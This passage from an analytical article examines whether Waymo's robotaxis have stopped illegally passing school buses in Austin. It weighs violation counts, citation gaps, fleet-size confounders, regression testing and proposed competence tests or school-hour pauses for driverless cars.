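So the update may have done nothing or halved the violations, but it almost certainly didn't cut them by 90% if the cars were meeting about as many buses as before. Chance affected the earlier count too, so the later rate could plausibly have been anything from a quarter of the earlier rate to double it.

The earlier period also includes days when Waymo was already installing the update, and the last five of the 19 violations happened on those days. Leaving them out lowers the expected number of violations to about 6.5, and the apparent improvement almost disappears.

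Fleet size could change the answer more than any of this. If Waymo's cars met 50% more buses in the later period, we would expect 11.5 violations at the old rate. Six or fewer would then happen only about 6% of the time, which would hint at real improvement. If different routes had halved the cars' encounters with buses, six violations would look like a deterioration. Routes with more divided roads would also give the cars fewer chances to break the law.

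Raw counts of violations will become harder to interpret as Waymo's fleet grows. Claims Journal reports that Waymo plans to expand its fleet fivefold, to 20,000 cars. If each car halved its failure rate over the same period and met as many buses as before, total violations would still rise to two and a half times their earlier level.

### "No citations since March"

Waymo said in November 2026 that it had received no citations since March. This could be much stronger evidence, although Bot Mutiny could not verify it. Almost 32 weeks passed between 1 April and the statement, but Austin's schools were open for far fewer. According to Community Impact (2025), the calendar has 40 school days from 1 April to 28 May, and classes resumed on 18 August. If the autumn had as many days off as the year before, there were about 52 more school days by 6 November.

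That makes 92 school days, on which Waymo's cars would have committed about 31 violations at the autumn 2025 rate. Luck can't plausibly explain a drop from 31 to none. The rule of three works for days as well as encounters. It gives an upper limit of three citations in 92 days, or one every 31 school days, which is about a tenth of the old rate.

The improvement may have begun earlier. Public reports mention no Austin violation between 14 January and 25 March. At the old rate, there would have been about 14 in those 41 school days. Nobody appears to have published a full count for that period, so some violations may not have reached the news. But if the gap is real, most of the improvement came two months after the November update, and something other than the update probably caused it. This would fit NHTSA's finding that most of the incidents it identified happened after the update, since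 those incidents could all have happened before April.

Citations also miss some failures. The first known case of the fault that led to the recall happened on 22 September 2025. Waymo found it through its own monitoring and received no citation for it. The software and human reviewers that screen Austin's footage may miss other failures.

If screening catches 60% of violations, the upper limit for the 92 days would be five violations (3/0.6) instead of three. But the comparison with autumn 2025 would barely change, because the same screening would have missed 40% of violations then too. The comparison would be misleading if the district had fewer working cameras in 2026 or had become slower to issue citations. The district could settle the question by publishing its own count, with the number of buses that had working cameras each month.

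Waymo may also have kept its cars away from bus stops, as Koopman had suggested. That would protect children, but it would not show that the cars had become better at stopping.

### Separating the recordings from everything else

If the improvement is real, the district's recordings may have contributed to it, but so may other changes made over the same months. In February 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the company was developing fixes for the school bus incidents and had already added some to its software, according to The Verge. Waymo may also have changed its instructions to remote assistance agents after the wrong answer the NTSB described. A rule that agents must never release a car beside a stopped school bus would prevent such violations without any model training.

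Violations may also fall by chance. People tend to complain after an unusually bad run of failures, and a more ordinary run often follows even if nobody fixes anything. The district therefore couldn't tell from a fall in violations alone whether Waymo had trained on the recordings.

Waymo could answer part of the question with information it already has. It told NHTSA that it knew which software each vehicle had, and five violations happened while it was installing the November update. If all five involved cars with the old software, that would be decent evidence that the update helped. The chance of that result would be 1 in 32 (0.5^5) if updated cars accounted for half of the encounters and the update made no difference. Holidays, weather and fleet size couldn't explain it, because both groups of cars were on the same streets in the same weeks.

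Outsiders could make a similar comparison for the bus recordings if Waymo's release notes disclosed which release first used them and when it reached Austin. But a release usually contains many changes, so the comparison would measure their combined effect. Even the November update, which Waymo issued outside its normal schedule, included other changes to how the cars behaved around buses.

To isolate the effect of the recordings, Waymo would have to train two versions of its model that were identical except that only one used them, as Anthropic did with its two constitutions. It could then run both versions on scenes it had kept out of training. Suppose it has 1,000 such scenes from ordinary bus routes, some with the bus's lights off. The version without the recordings fails in 40 of them. The version with the recordings fails in 25, because it fixes 20 of those failures but introduces five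 new ones.

The two versions differ on 25 scenes. If the recordings had no effect, each difference would be equally likely to favour either version, and a split of 20 to 5 or better in favour of the recordings would happen only about once in 500 tries. Waymo should still repeat the training with different random starting values, because two models trained on the same data can differ by chance.

Someone outside the company should choose the scenes, and the district's violation clips would help them decide where to film. Waymo might reasonably object that a second training run costs too much for four hours of recordings. Fine-tuning two copies of an existing model would be cheaper, though it might miss effects that appear only in full training. Finding no difference would still be useful, because other school districts could then offer something better than an afternoon of recordings from a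 parking lot.

### Testing again after every update

An update introduced the fault that led to the recall, and as Koopman argues, a new fault undermines safety claims based on miles driven before it appeared. Emergency officials in Austin and San Francisco have complained of similar regressions.

Developers try to catch such faults with regression tests, which are fixed sets of situations they run on each new version before release. For school buses, the set could include simulations of every violation the district has recorded. Waymo told NHTSA that it had validated the November update before installing it, but did not describe the tests. A car still illegally passed a bus on 1 December. The tests may have covered only the fault the engineers had already found.

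A fixed set of tests also becomes less informative as engineers adjust the software to pass it. Chuck Cook's left turn has this weakness as a measure of Tesla's progress. The people running the tests should therefore keep some scenes secret and replace others from time to time.

Counting violations on the road is too slow to show by itself whether the fix worked. If Waymo's fleet needed 100 school weeks to support a claimed failure rate of at most one in 100,000, the company would have replaced the software many times before the count was finished. Simulation and test tracks have to supply most of the evidence before release, and road counts can then show whether those tests missed something.

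Outsiders can do more of the checking themselves with a chatbot than with a self-driving car. If the company's terms allowed it, a disability group could send the chatbot the same 3,000 questions after each update and count the answers that a screen reader garbles. A school district can't test Waymo's next release on 3,000 school bus encounters without Waymo's help.

### Tests before cars drive near schools

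Koopman wants companies to demonstrate basic competence before their cars share the road with children. He suggests that federal vehicle standards include tests of how automated cars respond to school buses, red lights, stop signs, pedestrian crossings and railway crossings. He accepts that passing would not prove a car safe, but the tests would keep clearly incapable cars off the road. They would also give regulators a stronger basis for a recall if a car passed and then broke the same rules in traffic.

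He also proposes a points system like the one for human drivers' licences. Repeated violations would force a company to take its cars off the road or keep them out of the situations they handle badly. The NTSB's final report may recommend such measures, but its recommendations aren't binding. Koopman notes that NHTSA has failed to respond satisfactorily to several of them, dating as far back as 2015.

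Others have designed more general tests. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) sets out a Driver Licensing Test and a Driving Intelligence Test, with field tests at Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track. The League of American Bicyclists wants Congress to require a "vision test" with minimum standards for a car's sensors and perception, according to CleanTechnica (2025). A vision test might identify a car that can't detect a stop arm at dusk, but it probably wouldn't reveal the fault behind the recall, which affected cars that had already reacted to the bus.

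State permits don't reliably fill this gap. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026) describes a formal series of permits in California, a state authorisation in Texas and self-certification in Pennsylvania. California requires 30 days of road testing before it grants a deployment permit for passenger service, but a company that tested in July would encounter hardly any school buses.

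A stricter approach would pause driverless cars during school hours until they had passed a suitable test. Koopman and Missy Cummings, the former NHTSA adviser, both discussed a school-hours pause with The Verge. The Verge noted that Peña had not committed to keeping Waymo's cars away from buses while the company collected data and tested. Cummings estimated that a pause lasting until Waymo had retrained its model could take weeks or months.

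Collecting the evidence doesn't have to take as long. If ten cars with human safety drivers followed bus routes and each met 20 stopped buses a day, together they would meet 3,000 in 15 school days. The safety drivers could prevent most dangerous passes, and the company would count each intervention as a failure.

The main argument against a pause is still Waymo's low rate of serious crashes. Shepardson (2026) reports that Waymo also told the Senate its safety work had recently been independently audited. A reader replying to Koopman's post asked whether worse behaviour in a few rare situations might be acceptable if it came with many fewer deaths and injuries.

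It might be, if those were the only choices. Waymo can also point out that nobody has reported a collision in any of the 26 known Austin violations. But by the rule of three, 26 passes without a collision only put an upper limit of about 12% (3/26) on the chance of hitting someone on each pass. The true figure is probably far lower because, as Waymo told NHTSA, the cars' sensors still scan for pedestrians while passing a bus, but 26 violations are too few to establish that.

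The crash figures are a reason not to pause the cars citywide, but they are not a reason to avoid routing the cars away from active bus stops until they pass a test. The detours would add a few minutes to some trips, but few passengers would need to switch to a human driver, so the fleet would keep most of its safety advantage.
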